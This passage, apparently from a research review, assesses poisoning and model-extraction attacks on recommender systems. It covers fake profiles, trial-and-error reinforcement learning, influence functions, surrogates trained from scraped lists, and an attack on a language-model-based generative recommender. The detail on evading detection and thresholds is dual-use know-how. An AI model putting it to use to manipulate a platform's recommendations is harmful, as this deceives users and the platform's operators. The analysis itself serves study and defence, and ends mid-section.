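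*Model-Agnostic Poisoning Attacks on Recommender Systems via PPO* (Agate, Lo Re and colleagues, 2025) trains its attack program mostly on simulated recommenders. The program starts with real user histories and can add or remove items or change ratings. It trained for 1.5 million steps, which would not be feasible on a live platform. With fake profiles equal to 3% of users, the attack reached a hit ratio of about 0.25 against a neural recommender, compared with 0.02 for random copied profiles and 0.095 for profiles that paired the target with popular items.

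This is better evidence for copied histories than the original CopyAttack results, because the attack clearly beat a method that needs only a list of popular items. It still doesn't show how much the histories contributed and how much the long training did. The attack also needs many accounts, equal to 3% of users, the same share that RAGAN used on musical instruments. Agate and colleagues describe the profiles as realistic but leave systematic testing against detectors to future work.

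The experiment used ratings from MovieLens and the public Netflix Prize dataset, and kept only interactions from before the end of 2005 to make the two comparable. It therefore shows what can transfer between two platforms in the same period, but does not test how well old histories work on current users.

### A language model in place of user data

*LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model's general knowledge instead of another platform's users. Its system, Agent4SR, gives the model basic information about the target item, such as its title and category, and asks what kind of person would like it. For a large curved monitor, the answer might include an age, an occupation and an interest in gaming. The system then asks the model to play that character and say whether they would want the monitor,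 and discards the character if the answer is no.

The model selects a varied group from the remaining characters. Each character then chooses, rates and reviews other products, consulting its most recent and most relevant past actions to keep its behaviour consistent. These reviews also mention features of the target item, so a recommender that uses review text may learn to associate the target with largely unrelated products.

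Gu and colleagues report that Agent4SR is more effective and harder to detect than earlier attacks that need equally little data. It does not need a matching platform or a ready-made knowledge graph. The results call for some caution because the language model's training text may have included public research datasets and discussions of the items in them. In that case, the simulated attacker would have more information about the tastes of people in the dataset than about those of a private shop's customers.

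### Whether an attacker could get the knowledge

Attacks such as CopyAttack need user histories from another platform with a similar catalogue. Zhang and Chen give the example of using eBay profiles to attack Amazon. eBay's histories are likely to be as hard to get as Amazon's own, so an attacker who copies from another platform often faces the same access problem at a different company.

The attacker could get around this by using an old public dataset, though Agate and colleagues' experiment leaves open how much the data's age matters. The attacker could also be the other platform itself. The extended CopyAttack paper suggests that one shopping site might use its own customers' behaviour to attack a competitor, and gives Taobao and JD.com as an example. A large platform would have the data, but unlike a seller who wants to promote one product, it would probably care more about making the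 competitor's recommendations worse, which these experiments don't measure.

Neither route helps with a new product or one sold on only one platform. CopyAttack can copy only people who already have the target item, and in those cases there would be none. Fan and colleagues list items missing from the source platform as future work. *Knowledge-enhanced Black-box Attacks for Recommendations* also describes CopyAttack as unsuitable for general use because data from a matching platform are usually lacking. Zhang and Chen's objection is therefore largely right for attacks that copy users. It does not apply to PC-Attack's outside data, which can come from any platform, but that attack needs records from the target platform instead.

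Item attributes are much easier to obtain. A seller knows the product they are promoting, and the shop's pages list the brand, category and description of everything else. Ready-made knowledge graphs are less complete. The ones used for KGAttack cover 64% of the films in MovieLens-1M, 22% of the musicians on Last.FM and less than 5% of the books on Book-Crossing. An attacker could fill some of the gaps from the product pages or with a language model.

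Since PoisonRec did almost as well without attributes, poor attribute data would not stop the attack. Losing the feedback would weaken it more. On MovieLens-1M, choosing companions from the graph without feedback gave a hit ratio of 0.398, compared with 0.672 for KGAttack and 0.610 for PoisonRec. Gu and colleagues argue that such repeated feedback is rarely available in practice.

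## Experiments in which the attacker learns from the target's responses, and the need for retraining

An attacker who has neither the platform's records nor outside knowledge can still learn by trial and error. PoisonRec works this way, and it did almost as well as KGAttack without using any facts about the items. Zhang and Chen's second objection, that attackers cannot retrain the target model, applies to this method. How serious the objection is depends on how many times the target must train during the attack, and that number differs widely between attacks that researchers treat alike.

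### Learning by trial and error

Song, Li and colleagues (2020), in *PoisonRec*, use reinforcement learning to improve fake profiles from one attempt to the next. Against a model that learns only in training, each round has five steps:

1. A program called the policy composes a batch of fake profiles, picking each item with probabilities that it can adjust.
2. The attacker's accounts carry out those actions on the platform.
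3. The platform trains its model on data that now include them.
4. The attacker counts how often the platform recommends the target item.
5. The policy makes the choices that led to a high count more likely in the next batch.

In the camping shop, the policy might begin by pairing the flask with random products. A rope would get a low count, while a tent and a stove would get the highest. After enough attempts, the policy would mostly choose the tent and the stove, even though the attacker has never seen the purchase table.

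Song and colleagues tested the method on eight recommendation algorithms and four datasets. According to Zhang and Chen, the count in step 4 covers recommendations to all users. An outsider would have to estimate it from spy users.

### Waiting for the platform to train

As Zhang and Chen point out, an outsider cannot order a platform to retrain. An attack such as Leg-UP, which is designed on a surrogate model, needs only one scheduled training run, but PoisonRec's loop needs a new run for every batch.

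If the policy needs 200 rounds, a number chosen only for illustration, and the platform retrains once a day, the attack takes 200 days. The table gives the time for other schedules. The row for 25 rounds matches the KGAttack experiments, in which the attacker had 75 fake profiles and read the spy users' lists after every three profiles.

| Rounds | Weekly training | Daily training | Hourly updates | Updates every 10 minutes |
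|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 week | 1 day | 1 hour | 10 minutes |
| 25 | 25 weeks | 25 days | 25 hours | about 4 hours |
| 200 | almost 4 years | 200 days | about 8 days | about 33 hours |

A seller might be willing to wait 25 days. Over 200 days, the catalogue and customers' tastes may change so much that what the seller learned early on no longer applies.

The attacker also has to know when the platform retrains. In *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation*, which introduced LOKI, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) assume that an outsider does not know this. If the platform retrains once a week and the attacker reads the recommendation lists every day, six of every seven readings cannot reflect the latest profiles. The attacker's policy would then adjust to changes that its profiles did not cause.

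The attacker also cannot undo a failed attempt. In a laboratory, the researcher can delete each batch of fake profiles before testing the next, so each result reflects only one batch. On a working platform, earlier batches stay in the data. If the target item rises in round 40, the cause may be the latest batch, the 39 before it or the combination. The attacker could close the old accounts, but the operator may keep their records, and closing an account does not reverse past training.

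An attack that uses three new accounts per round, like KGAttack, would also need 600 accounts for 200 rounds. Reusing accounts would save money, but their longer histories might make them easier to detect.

### Platforms that train continuously

Some large platforms update their models far more often than once a day. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system built at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, that keeps training after the model is in service. It reads users' actions as they arrive and pairs each one with the information the model had when it made the recommendation. The system can retrieve that information from storage days later, so a delayed purchase still becomes a training example.

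Most of the model's parameters are vectors for individual users, items and other categories. The rest are the weights of a neural network that all users share. Monolith sends the changed vectors to the machines that serve recommendations every few minutes, and the shared weights once a day. Fake activity could therefore change a target item's vector, and its position in people's recommendation lists, within minutes.

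ByteDance had a commercial reason to build a system that keeps training its models on new data. Liu and colleagues trained a model on five days of advertising data, then replayed the next two days, updating the model at different intervals. They measured how often it scored a clicked advertisement above one that was not clicked. It did so 79.66% of the time with updates every five hours and 79.80% with updates every half hour, compared with about 79.4% for a model that was not updated after the first five days. In a live test on one advertising model, continuous training improved the same measure by 14% to 18% on each of seven days. The size of this gain, much larger than in the replay, presumably depends on how out of date the comparison model was.

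Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, found that more than 10% of the vectors in a ByteDance production system changed within ten minutes of training. For the largest models, copying that many vectors to the serving machines can take more than ten minutes. Yu and colleagues propose doing some of the training on the serving machines, which cut the delay to less than a second in their tests.

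*GenPage* (2026) reports a slower schedule at Netflix, where the model that builds the homepage is updated once a day. Each update starts from the previous day's model and uses the latest day's data and a sample of older data. Netflix also occasionally runs a much larger training pass over a long period of history, because retraining from scratch every day would cost too much.

On Netflix's schedule, the 200-round attack still takes 200 days. On a platform that updates its model every ten minutes, the waiting falls to a day and a half, and the attacker doesn't need to trigger retraining because the platform does it continually. Zhang and Chen's claim that retraining puts these attacks out of reach is therefore too strong for platforms of that kind.

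However, continuous training makes some of the other difficulties worse. When each update builds on the last, the attacker cannot return to a clean model between rounds. Real customers also keep changing the model, so the target item may rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the attack. With 50 spy users, the hit ratio would move in steps of two percentage points, and the attacker could not tell a small success from a chance change in one spy's list.

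To save memory, Monolith also waits to create a vector for a user or item until it has appeared a certain number of times, which could hinder an attacker. Operators can set this threshold separately for each model. A new account with four purchases might fall below it, as might an obscure product. The attacker could get past the threshold with more actions, but wouldn't know how many were enough.

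These reports come from very large companies. A small shop may well retrain once a week or less often, so an attacker learning by trial and error would have to wait much longer for each result. The shop might still be the easier target in other respects, since a few accounts make up a larger share of its users.

### Moving a model without retraining it

Some attacks take effect before the target model is retrained. In the CopyAttack and KGAttack experiments, fake profiles changed the recommendations of the target model, PinSage, even though its parameters were fixed. This is possible because PinSage calculates the vectors for users and items from the links between them.

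For example, in a simplified version of the camping shop, each product has two fixed numbers, the first for camping and the second for climbing. The tent, stove and lamp are (1, 0), and the rope and flask are (0, 1). The system makes a vector for each customer by averaging the products they bought. Ana bought a tent and a stove, so her vector is (1, 0). Eva bought a rope and a flask, so hers is (0, 1). Dan bought a stove and a rope, so his is (½, ½). The system then makes a final vector for each product by averaging the vectors of the customers who bought it. Only Eva bought the flask, so its final vector is (0, 1). Dan and Eva both bought the rope, so its final vector is (¼, ¾).

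A product's score for Ana is the dot product of its final vector with hers. The lamp scores 1, because both of its buyers bought only camping products. The rope scores 0.25 and the flask scores zero. The attacker's account then buys a tent, a stove and a flask, which gives it the vector (⅔, ⅓). The flask's final vector becomes (⅓, ⅔), the average of Eva's vector and the fake account's. This raises the flask's score for Ana to 0.33, above the rope's, as happened when the shop compared customers directly. The fixed numbers and the averaging rule, which stand in for the trained parameters, have not changed.

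If 99 people with Eva's tastes had bought the flask, the same fake account would have raised the flask's score for Ana to only 0.007. The scores of products with few buyers are therefore much easier to change.

Fan and colleagues chose PinSage, a more elaborate method, partly because companies have used it. PinSage multiplies the averages by trained weights and can repeat this over several layers, but the weights can stay fixed while the links change. The operator still has to add the new links and recalculate the vectors. If the operator does this overnight, each round of the attack again takes a day, though the platform doesn't have to retrain the model.

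Between training runs, fake accounts cannot change the item vectors in matrix factorisation, and in SASRec a fake account's actions affect only that account's recommendations. An attacker who doesn't know the model therefore cannot tell whether an unchanged hit ratio means that the fake profiles are ineffective or that the model has not yet trained on them.

### What each attack required

Zhang and Chen say that PC-Attack requires outside knowledge, PoisonRec requires retraining, and CopyAttack, KGAttack and Leg-UP require both. The experiments support only part of this classification.

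| Attack | Zhang and Chen's objection | How often the target trained on fake profiles |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonRec | retraining | each round if the model learns only in training; never in the later PinSage test |
| CopyAttack | both | never |
| KGAttack | both | never for PinSage; repeatedly for two other targets |
| Leg-UP | both | once, after the attacker had finished the profiles |
| PC-Attack | outside knowledge | once, after the attacker had finished the profiles |

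The objection does not apply to CopyAttack's experiments. Fan and colleagues state that the target's structure and parameters were fixed after its initial training. PoisonRec also worked without retraining when *Knowledge-enhanced Black-box Attacks for Recommendations* ran it against the fixed PinSage model. Whether PoisonRec needs retraining depends on the type of target, since its policy needs only some response to learn from.

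Zhang and Chen are partly right about KGAttack. Besides PinSage, the experiments included NeuMF, a neural recommender, and KGCN, which uses a knowledge graph. Both had to be retrained on the polluted data before the attack could have any effect. If they were retrained before every reading of the spy users' lists, each target item required 25 training runs. The researchers kept the target models small for efficiency and trained them for only 5 to 20 passes over the data. Training an operator's production model 25 times would cost far more, but the operator pays for that training and would do it anyway.

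The treatment of the last two attacks is inconsistent. In both Leg-UP and PC-Attack, the attacker prepares the profiles without a response from the target, injects them, and waits for one training run. If one run counts as a need for retraining, it should count for both. By that standard, almost every data poisoning attack would be impractical, including a hand-made bandwagon attack.

KGAttack also works without undoing earlier attempts. Its published procedure adds three profiles in each round and never removes any, and the policy learns during a single attack. CopyAttack likewise uses all the profiles it has injected so far as its current state. Poor profiles from early rounds stay in the attack and count against the budget, but the attacker doesn't need a clean copy of the platform's data.

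### A more informative signal than a real list

In the KGAttack experiments, the attacker's policy learned from a reward based on the ranking against 100 random items, the same ranking used to report results. For the PinSage results, this additional advantage matters more than retraining.

The MovieLens-1M data contain 3,532 films, and a film ranked 500th would usually earn the attacker a reward. On a real service that shows 20 films, the attacker would see no effect until the film reached the top 20 of the whole catalogue, so a batch of profiles that moved it from 3,000th to 500th would appear to have failed.

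On a real platform, the policy could therefore spend many rounds without any reward. The attacker might have to start with profiles that already get the item onto some lists, or read much longer lists if the platform allows it. Even after rewards appeared, KGAttack's policy would have little to learn from, because 75 profiles produce only 25 rewards and the attacker cannot tell which of the three profiles sharing a reward helped.

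PoisonRec's scores in these experiments have the same limitation, since the researchers ran it under the same conditions. The results therefore don't show that either attack could learn from the lists a real customer would see.

### Replacing the target with a simulator

To avoid repeated trials on the target, LOKI's attacker trains several recommenders on a copy of the platform's records and practises on those. Zhang, Li and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot make the target retrain, that platforms limit how often outsiders can get feedback, and that a single retraining run takes from a few hours to days.

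The simulator combines its recommenders by voting. If *M* models rank an item and model *m* has weight *w*, the item's score is

score(*i*) = −(1/*M*) × Σ *w*ₘ × rankₘ(*i*).

If two equally weighted models rank the flask third and ninth, for example, its score is −6. The best possible score is −1, for an item that both models rank first. An attacker with some feedback from the target could give more weight to the models that behave most like it.

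LOKI attacks recommenders that predict a user's next action, so the order of the fake actions can matter. A fake customer who buys a tent, then a stove, then a flask produces two training examples, one in which a stove follows a tent and one in which a flask follows a tent and a stove. With enough such customers, the model may learn to recommend the flask to people who have just bought camping equipment.

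Choosing each action from the full catalogue would give the program too many possibilities to explore, so Zhang, Li and colleagues divide the items into groups. One group contains the target items, another contains items that the intended audience has already chosen, and each of the others contains items with similar patterns of use. At each step, the program chooses a group and then draws an item from it. It receives a higher reward when the fake sequence raises the target items' scores in the simulator.

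### Estimating the effect of a fake sample

An attacker who practises on a simulator doesn't have to wait for the platform, but retraining the simulator after every attempt would still be slow. LOKI uses an influence function, a statistical tool for calculating how one extra data point changes a fitted model, to estimate what retraining would do.

Let *L* be the training loss and θ̂ the parameters that minimise its average over the *N* genuine samples. Suppose the attacker adds a fake sample *z* with a small weight ε. The new parameters minimise

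(1/*N*) × Σ *L*(*z*ᵢ; θ) + ε *L*(*z*; θ),

and for small ε they differ from the old ones by approximately

−ε *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*; θ̂).

The gradient ∇*L*(*z*; θ̂) points in the direction that worsens the model's fit to the fake sample, so the minus sign moves the parameters towards a better fit. The Hessian, *H*, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It measures how quickly the model's fit to the genuine data worsens as the parameters move. Multiplying by its inverse makes the parameters change more in directions that the genuine data constrain less.

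A full extra sample has a weight of about 1/*N*. If *f* is the model's score for the target item and a particular user, the sample changes that score by approximately

−(1/*N*) × ∇*f*(θ̂)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*; θ̂).

LOKI uses this estimate to calculate the reward, so it can judge a fake sample without training the simulator again.

A model with one parameter shows how close the approximation is. Suppose a site predicts that everyone will give a film its average rating, θ, and the film has 100 ratings that average 3. The loss for a rating *z* is ½(*z* − θ)². For a fake rating of 5, the gradient is 3 − 5 = −2. The Hessian is 1, so the formula predicts that the average will rise by 2/100, or 0.02. The actual new average is 305/101, a rise of 0.0198.

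The estimate is much worse for a large attack. With 100 fake ratings of 5, adding up the individual effects gives a rise of 2, to an average of 5, but the true average is 4. An obscure product can easily receive more fake actions than genuine ones, so the formula may be least accurate for the items that attackers most want to promote. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but with neural networks, training often stops before that point.

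The Hessian's size is a practical obstacle. The Amazon data in the LOKI experiments have 22,363 users and 12,101 items. A model with 32 numbers for each would have about 1.1 million parameters, and its Hessian would have more than a trillion entries. Zhang, Li and colleagues use a method that approximates the product of the Hessian's inverse and the gradient without writing out the Hessian.

### What LOKI achieved, and what it needed

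Zhang, Li and colleagues tested LOKI on purchases and reviews of beauty products, aiming to promote 20 target items to 20 chosen users. The attacker controlled about 671 accounts, equal to 3% of the number of real users. Each account could take up to 15 actions, for a total of up to about 10,000, compared with 146,031 in the real data.

Against FPMC, a recommender that combines a user's general taste with the order of recent choices, LOKI reached a display rate of 0.055, so each target item appeared on average in the top ten of about one of the 20 users. Across the experiments, LOKI's display rate was more than eight times that of the best simple method. It gained less against a recommender that ignores the order of actions, which fits the idea that much of its strength comes from planting sequences of actions.

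The absolute effect was small for so many accounts, although the task was hard because the attacker had to spread the effort over 20 products. Zhang, Li and colleagues say an attacker can easily buy accounts on the underground market, but they do not estimate the price.

They also argue that the platform would not notice the fake accounts, because the distribution of history lengths looks similar before and after the attack. This is weak evidence, because adding 3% more users would barely change the overall distribution even if every fake history were unusual. A history of 15 actions is also more than twice as long as the real average of 6.5.

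It is also unclear how well the simulator worked against an unfamiliar target. The paper describes a "leave-one-out" design, which suggests that the simulator excluded the target's algorithm, but also describes the simulator as combining all the methods. If the target's algorithm was included, the attacker had a considerable advantage. The abstract mentions two datasets and four target models, but the reported results cover only one dataset and two models.

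LOKI's most demanding requirement is that the attacker can see the full activity history of every user on the platform, which Zhang and Chen say outsiders cannot get. The attack therefore addresses the objection about retraining, but only by making a stronger assumption about access. Yang and colleagues' experiments with half the data suggest that an attack designed on a surrogate might still work with less, but the LOKI experiments did not test this.

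*Targeted Data Poisoning Attack on News Recommendation System by Content Perturbation* (2022) follows the same design, using an offline substitute and an influence estimator to avoid retraining, but its attacker alters news articles instead of creating sequences of purchases.

### Querying before injecting

*AlignPoison* (2026) sets out a threat model for generative recommenders, which produce recommendations much as a language model produces text. The attacker needs neither the platform's records nor a long series of retraining runs. The attacker can see the catalogue, submit any history to the deployed system, read the top recommendations, and add a limited share of fake histories to the training data.

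In this conditional attack, the attacker chooses a target item and a trigger, and tries to make the system recommend the target to people whose latest action involved the trigger. In the camping shop, the system might recommend the flask only to customers who had just bought a stove. *AlignPoison* defines success by what the system recommends after it has retrained on the polluted data. The attacker therefore needs the platform to train on the fake histories, but does not need a new training run for every query.

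This approach fits a daily or weekly training schedule better than PoisonRec's loop does. The attacker can query the current model many times, design the profiles from its recommendations, and then wait for the next retraining. But the platform must accept invented histories and return recommendations for them, which is the same access that model extraction requires.

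## Experiments in which the attacker copies the model through queries

Zhang and Chen exempt model extraction from their verdict because it doesn't require outside knowledge or need the target to be retrained after each attempt. They also consider it universal, since an attacker can run almost any attack, including a white-box one, on the surrogate and then transfer it to the target.

### Training a surrogate on ranked lists

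Yue and colleagues' attacker has no real histories, so the attacker invents them from the target's recommendations. The attacker starts with a random item, asks the target what should come next, adds one of the recommended items to the history and asks again, until the history reaches a set length. In the camping shop, a history might begin with a tent. If the shop recommends a stove, a lamp and a rope, the attacker might add the stove and submit a history of tent and stove. The target recommended every item after the first, which makes the history more plausible than a random one.

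The surrogate learns from the order of each list. Suppose the target returns *k* items and the surrogate gives the item in place *i* a score of *s*ᵢ. The loss for that list is

*L* = Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ⁻¹ max(*s*ᵢ₊₁ − *s*ᵢ + *m*₁, 0) + Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ max(*n*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ + *m*₂, 0),

where *n*ᵢ is the surrogate's score for an item drawn at random from outside the list, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are small margins. The first sum penalises the surrogate when an item fails to score at least *m*₁ more than the item listed below it. The second penalises it when a listed item fails to score at least *m*₂ more than an unlisted one.

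The table gives a worked example of the shop's list for the history "tent", with both margins set to 0.1. The flask is the only product not on the list.

| | Place on the shop's list | Surrogate's score before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stove | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Lamp | 2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Rope | 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Flask | none | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Before training, the lamp wrongly scores higher than the stove, which adds 0.9 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.4 to the loss. The flask also wrongly scores higher than the rope, which adds 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The other comparisons are in the right order by more than the margin, so the total is 0.7. After training, every comparison is in the right order by at least the margin, so the loss is zero. A list of 100 items gives 99 comparisons between neighbouring items and 100 with unlisted items, so the attacker learns a lot from each answer.

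### Attacking through the surrogate

With the surrogate, the attacker can compute how a small change to a user's history would change the scores, which the real system never reveals. To pollute a real user's history, the attacker first adds the target item to the end as a placeholder. The surrogate's gradients show how the placeholder's vector would have to change to raise the target item's score further. The attacker finds the real items whose vectors are closest to this changed vector, tries each in the placeholder's position, keeps the one that raises the score most, and repeats this for the next position. If the surrogate is accurate, the same additions will raise the target item in the real system's recommendations, even if that system isn't retrained.

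The attacker can also use the surrogate to design fake profiles for data poisoning, which the target must then train on once, as with Leg-UP. Zhang and Chen list data poisoning among the uses of extraction, but by their standard on retraining, only extraction followed by pollution would be practical.

### How closely the surrogates match

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems*, re-ran Yue and colleagues' extraction method and compared it with a new version that gives each position in a list its own weight. The targets were SASRec, BERT4Rec (a transformer trained to fill in missing items) and NARM (a recurrent network, which reads a history one step at a time). The last two columns of the table show agreement, the share of the target's top ten items that are also in the surrogate's top ten.

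| Dataset | Target | HR@10, target | HR@10, Yue and colleagues' method | Agreement, Yue and colleagues' method | Agreement, position-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | NARM | 0.819 | 0.812 | 0.747 | 0.757 |
| MovieLens-1M | SASRec | 0.827 | 0.802 | 0.662 | 0.724 |
| MovieLens-1M | BERT4Rec | 0.794 | 0.775 | 0.581 | 0.631 |
| Steam | NARM | 0.848 | 0.806 | 0.722 | 0.763 |
| Steam | SASRec | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.702 | 0.782 |
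| Steam | BERT4Rec | 0.851 | 0.793 | 0.607 | 0.721 |
| Amazon Beauty | NARM | 0.517 | 0.370 | 0.381 | 0.468 |
| Amazon Beauty | SASRec | 0.493 | 0.483 | 0.423 | 0.433 |
| Amazon Beauty | BERT4Rec | 0.493 | 0.269 | 0.342 | 0.362 |

On the film and game data, the surrogates are nearly as accurate as the targets but recommend noticeably different items. For example, the surrogate of BERT4Rec on MovieLens-1M reached 98% of the target's hit ratio, but the two models ranked the same item first only about a third of the time. This agreement rate is more useful to an attacker than the hit ratio. The high hit ratios also suggest that the tests ranked each item against a random sample, which would hide disagreements near the top of the full list.

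The surrogates were much worse on the beauty products dataset, where the copy of BERT4Rec lost almost half of the target's accuracy. The dataset has more products (54,542) than users (40,226), and the average user has nine interactions. A shop with a large catalogue is probably more like this dataset than like MovieLens.

### Weighting the places on a list

Yue and colleagues' loss treats a mistake about the first two places in the same way as a mistake about places 99 and 100. Zhang and colleagues add a second term. They give place *j* the weight

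*p*(*j*) = exp(α^(*j*−1)/τ) / Σₜ exp(α^(*t*−1)/τ),

where α is below 1 and τ controls how evenly the weights spread, and they train the surrogate to distribute its own scores in the same proportions. The change raised agreement on the top ten in all nine cases, by 0.05 on average. They also ran ME-MIA, a more recent extraction method, and against the better of the two older methods the gain was under 0.03 in seven of the nine cases. They report a 23% improvement over Yue and colleagues' method on the sparse beauty data, but this holds only for NARM. For the other two targets it was 2% and 6%.

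They explain the benefit by arguing that people pay most attention to the top of a list, so the surrogate should give the top items the most weight. Their illustration gives three items weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but with the settings they used (α = 0.97 and a temperature of 0.5), the formula gives almost equal weights of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.31. Agreement on NARM's first choice for MovieLens-1M was about 18% higher with α at 0.97 than with the steeper decline at 0.7. That implies agreement of around 0.51 at 0.7, below the 0.571 that Yue and colleagues' method achieved. The benefit therefore probably comes from giving each place on a long list a slightly different weight, and has little to do with human attention.

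A more accurate copy of the model improved the attack only a little. With BERT4Rec on MovieLens-1M, the weighted loss raised the attack's success rate from 0.817 to 0.837. In the pollution tests, the attacker added ten actions to a history on MovieLens-1M and two on the other datasets. Overall, Zhang and colleagues report success rates of 0.93 to 0.98 for pollution against the black-box targets.

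### Historical logs

The same framework changes how the attacker chooses the items to add. A pure gradient method may pick items unrelated to the target item, such as a smart speaker to promote running headphones, and the odd combination could expose the attack. Zhang and colleagues therefore score each candidate partly by the gradient and partly by how often it occurs together with the target item, calculated from "historical logs". But their attacker has no training data and can only read truncated lists, so it lacks records of which products people view or buy together.

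The attacker might be able to use closeness of product categories instead, which the paper mentions as an alternative measure and which anyone can read off a shop's pages. The attacker could also leave this step out, because on its own it raised the success rate against BERT4Rec only from 0.817 to 0.819. The step is meant to conceal the attack, and the evidence that it does so is a comparison of the films added to one MovieLens user's history. The gradient method repeated the target film three times. The new method repeated it twice, but it also repeated two other films and put a children's film and a horror sequel among crime dramas. The paper describes the new method's sequence as highly stealthy, but a human reviewer might disagree.

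### Learning from lists that anyone can read

An attacker can avoid submitting histories if the site publishes lists of related items. *Reverse Attack* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) uses lists such as "customers who viewed this item also viewed". The attacker starts at a random product page, records the related items, moves to one of them (favouring those near the top) and repeats the process. Where a site offers only personal recommendations, the attacker opens accounts, rates random items and records the recommendations.

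This surrogate has no users in it. It gives each item a vector and learns to place related items close together. In its simplest form, the loss is

*L* = Σ max(*m* + *d*(*i*, *j*)² − *d*(*i*, *k*)², 0),

where *d* is the distance between two vectors, *j* is an item that the site lists beside *i*, *k* is one that it does not, and *m* is again a margin. If the shop lists the lamp beside the tent but never lists the flask there, training moves the lamp's vector towards the tent's and the flask's away from it. The full version also compares the angles between vectors and takes account of rankings and ratings.

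Zhang and colleagues collected lists from working websites, which the other extraction studies described here did not do. They sent no more than four requests a minute and report that no site blocked them. The next table shows what share of the site's top five, ten or twenty items the surrogate reproduced.

| Site | Items collected | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb, Manhattan | 5,000 | 97% | 97% | 96% |
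| Airbnb, United States | 50,000 | 83% | 81% | 66% |
| Amazon, books | 50,000 | 78% | 80% | 75% |
| Amazon, whole site | 50,000 | 75% | 74% | 50% |
| NetEase Music | 10,000 | 81% | | |
| MovieLens | 5,000 | 73% | 79% | 82% |

These figures are good evidence that an outsider can map part of a real site's recommendations, but weaker evidence about the rest of the site. The researchers drew their test items from the collected data, so the surrogate may have trained on some of the same lists it then reproduced. For Manhattan, they tested on all 5,000 items they had collected. The 50,000 products from Amazon are 0.014% of a catalogue of more than 350 million. An attacker would therefore do better to map one category thoroughly, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. They found that about three-quarters of Amazon's subcategories contain fewer than 10,000 items.

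Lists of related items also differ from the personal recommendations on a home page, but an attack that places a product beside a bestseller could still be very valuable to a seller.

### From the map to fake accounts

To promote a set of items, the attacker shifts their vectors in the surrogate model until they are close to those of many other items, then calculates which pairs of items would have to occur together more often to produce that shift. Each fake account performs 50 actions, 20 on the items in ten of these pairs and 30 on popular filler items. For ethical reasons, Zhang and colleagues tested this stage only on public datasets.

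HR@10 here is the share of top-ten places occupied by the ten items the attacker promotes together, which differs from the usual hit ratio. With fake users equal to 5% of real ones, the model-copying attack reached 25% against a matrix factorisation model on MovieLens-100k, compared with 12% for bandwagon profiles and 31% for an attack that knew the algorithm and all the data. With 1%, the three figures were 2.6%, 1.5% and 4.8%. The attacker thus gets fairly close to white-box results without the data, but the attack has much effect only with many fake users.

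The smallest attack, with 0.1% fake users, filled 6% of top-ten places in a dataset of Amazon books when the target compared items directly. The dataset has about eight million users, so the attack amounts to some 8,000 accounts and 400,000 actions. Attacking a subcategory required far fewer accounts. In the blues section of an Amazon music dataset, with 3,205 items and 6,772 users, 100 fake accounts filled 43% of places and ten filled 6%. The 100 accounts were still a large addition, with up to 5,000 ratings. The section has around 10,000 genuine ratings if blues albums are typical of the dataset, where items have about three ratings each.

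In another test, the target retrained ten times as new ratings arrived, and the attack stayed at 41% to 44%. But the attacker injected 5% fake users at every stage, so the test doesn't show how long the effect of a single injection would last.

### Using queries without a surrogate

*AlignPoison*, the October 2026 attack on generative recommenders, uses queries only to find the best items to put before a trigger, not to copy the model. Each fake history consists of a short prefix, the trigger and the target item. In the camping shop, the attacker might choose a tent as the prefix, a stove as the trigger and the flask as the target.

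The attacker queries the target with single items from the catalogue and builds candidate prefixes of at most two items from the returned lists. A prefix is useful if it is common in real customers' histories and the trigger is likely to follow it. The attacker cannot observe either, so *AlignPoison* estimates the first from how often the items appear in returned lists and the second from the trigger's rank when the attacker submits the prefix. It combines the estimates into a score *U* and draws each prefix *Q* with probability proportional to exp(*U*(*Q*)/α), where α is a different parameter from the one in the list weights. The smaller α is, the more the fake histories concentrate on the highest-scoring prefixes.

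The model attacked in the main experiments was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model trained to generate short codes that stand for items. The table shows how many percentage points the attack added to the target item's top-ten hit ratio when a history ended with the trigger.

| Dataset | Fake histories | Random prefix, no trigger | Random prefix, trigger | Chosen prefix, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
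| Amazon industrial products | 0.5% | 0.3 | 19.9 | 36.7 |
| Amazon industrial products | 1% | 0.1 | 43.3 | 52.4 |
| Amazon office products | 0.5% | 0.0 | 15.0 | 21.5 |
| Amazon office products | 1% | 0.0 | 33.5 | 33.9 |
| MicroLens (short videos) | 0.5% | 0.0 | 11.3 | 23.2 |
| MicroLens (short videos) | 1% | 1.3 | 9.8 | 23.0 |

Much of the effect came from putting a popular item directly before the target item, which takes no queries because the attacker only has to know a bestseller. Choosing the prefix through queries added another 0.4 to 17 points. This gain required both estimates. On office products with 0.5% fake histories, the attack raised the hit ratio in the top three by 16.6 points with both estimates, 11.2 with only the trigger's rank, 4.8 with only popularity, and 10.0 with random prefixes.

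The search for prefixes can work with few queries. On the video data, a budget of 20 queries gave a lift of 18.4 points, and a budget of 100 gave 22.5, close to the 23.2 from checking every candidate. These budgets presumably exclude the first pass through the catalogue, which could take thousands of queries. *AlignPoison* lists the need for sufficient access to the recommendation interface as a limitation and leaves weaker access to further study.

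A detector from 2015 caught at most 1.2% of the fake users at a threshold that also flagged 1% of real ones, which is about as good as guessing. Counting which items follow each other might detect the fake users more easily. On MicroLens, each target item appeared between one and five times in real users' histories, and in the fake histories it always came straight after the same popular video.

### What the queries would cost

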